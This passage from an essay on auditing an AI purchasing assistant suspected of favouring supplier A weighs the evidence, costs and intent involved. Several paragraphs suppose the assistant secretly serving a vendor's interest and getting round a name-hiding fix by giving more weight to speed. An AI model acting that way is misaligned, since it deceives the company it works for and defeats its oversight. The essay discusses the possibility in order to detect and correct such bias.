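Even if speed matters, the company may be able to find a better rule. It can write the real cost of delay into the assistant's instructions and rerun the 1,000 close calls. If A's wins fall to 530 and the total cost of purchases and delays doesn't rise, the company has no business reason to keep the old instructions. It can test many rules on old files in an afternoon, whereas an employer would need months to try out a new hiring test.

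The sequence puts the burden of explanation on the company, which knows the reasons for its purchases. But a false alarm can also force a company to defend itself. The first step therefore requires evidence that a specific practice causes the disparity, and a small p-value for A's total isn't enough.

### Whether to wait for proof of intent

One view is that a company should correct a biased system as soon as it knows the system causes the disparity, even if no one has proven intent. A supplier loses the same contracts whether the cause is a bribe or an alphabetical list. Intent is also the hardest thing to prove, and a rule that required proof of it would reward vendors for keeping poor records. The New Jersey justices took a similar approach to the ballot drawings when they suggested safeguards without finding fraud.

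The opposing view is that correcting a pattern without understanding the motive can do harm or fail. If A won more often because it offered free warranties, forcing an even split would take 100 awards from the better bidder. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about hiring, where rewarding variety can reduce success if the groups' chances really differ. If the assistant is pursuing A's interests, hiding the names may only lead it to favour A by giving more weight to speed.

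The warranty example is a good reason to establish the cause before changing the awards, but it has nothing to do with intent. The assistant might also find another way to help A, which is a reason to keep testing after the correction. Neither point justifies leaving a known bias in place while lawyers look for a motive.

How much evidence the company needs depends on what it plans to do. Suppose a real bias would cost it $1 million a year. A flag with a 1.6 percent chance of being right still implies an expected loss of $16,000 a year, which justifies spending $500 to rerun old files with the names exchanged. Replacing the assistant for $200,000 would pay for itself within a year only if the probability of bias were above 20 percent. Shuffling the bids costs almost nothing, so the company can do it immediately.

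Before changing anything, the company should save the model version, its instructions and its stored memory. Otherwise the correction could destroy the evidence of what caused the bias.

Accusing somebody requires much stronger evidence, as the de Berk case shows. The company would need proof of intent before claiming publicly that its vendor had rigged the awards. Intent also affects how far the company should trust the vendor's other products. Shuffling the bids is enough if the assistant favoured A because the bids were listed alphabetically, but if the vendor secretly made it favour A, the company should check every other decision it has left to that vendor's software.
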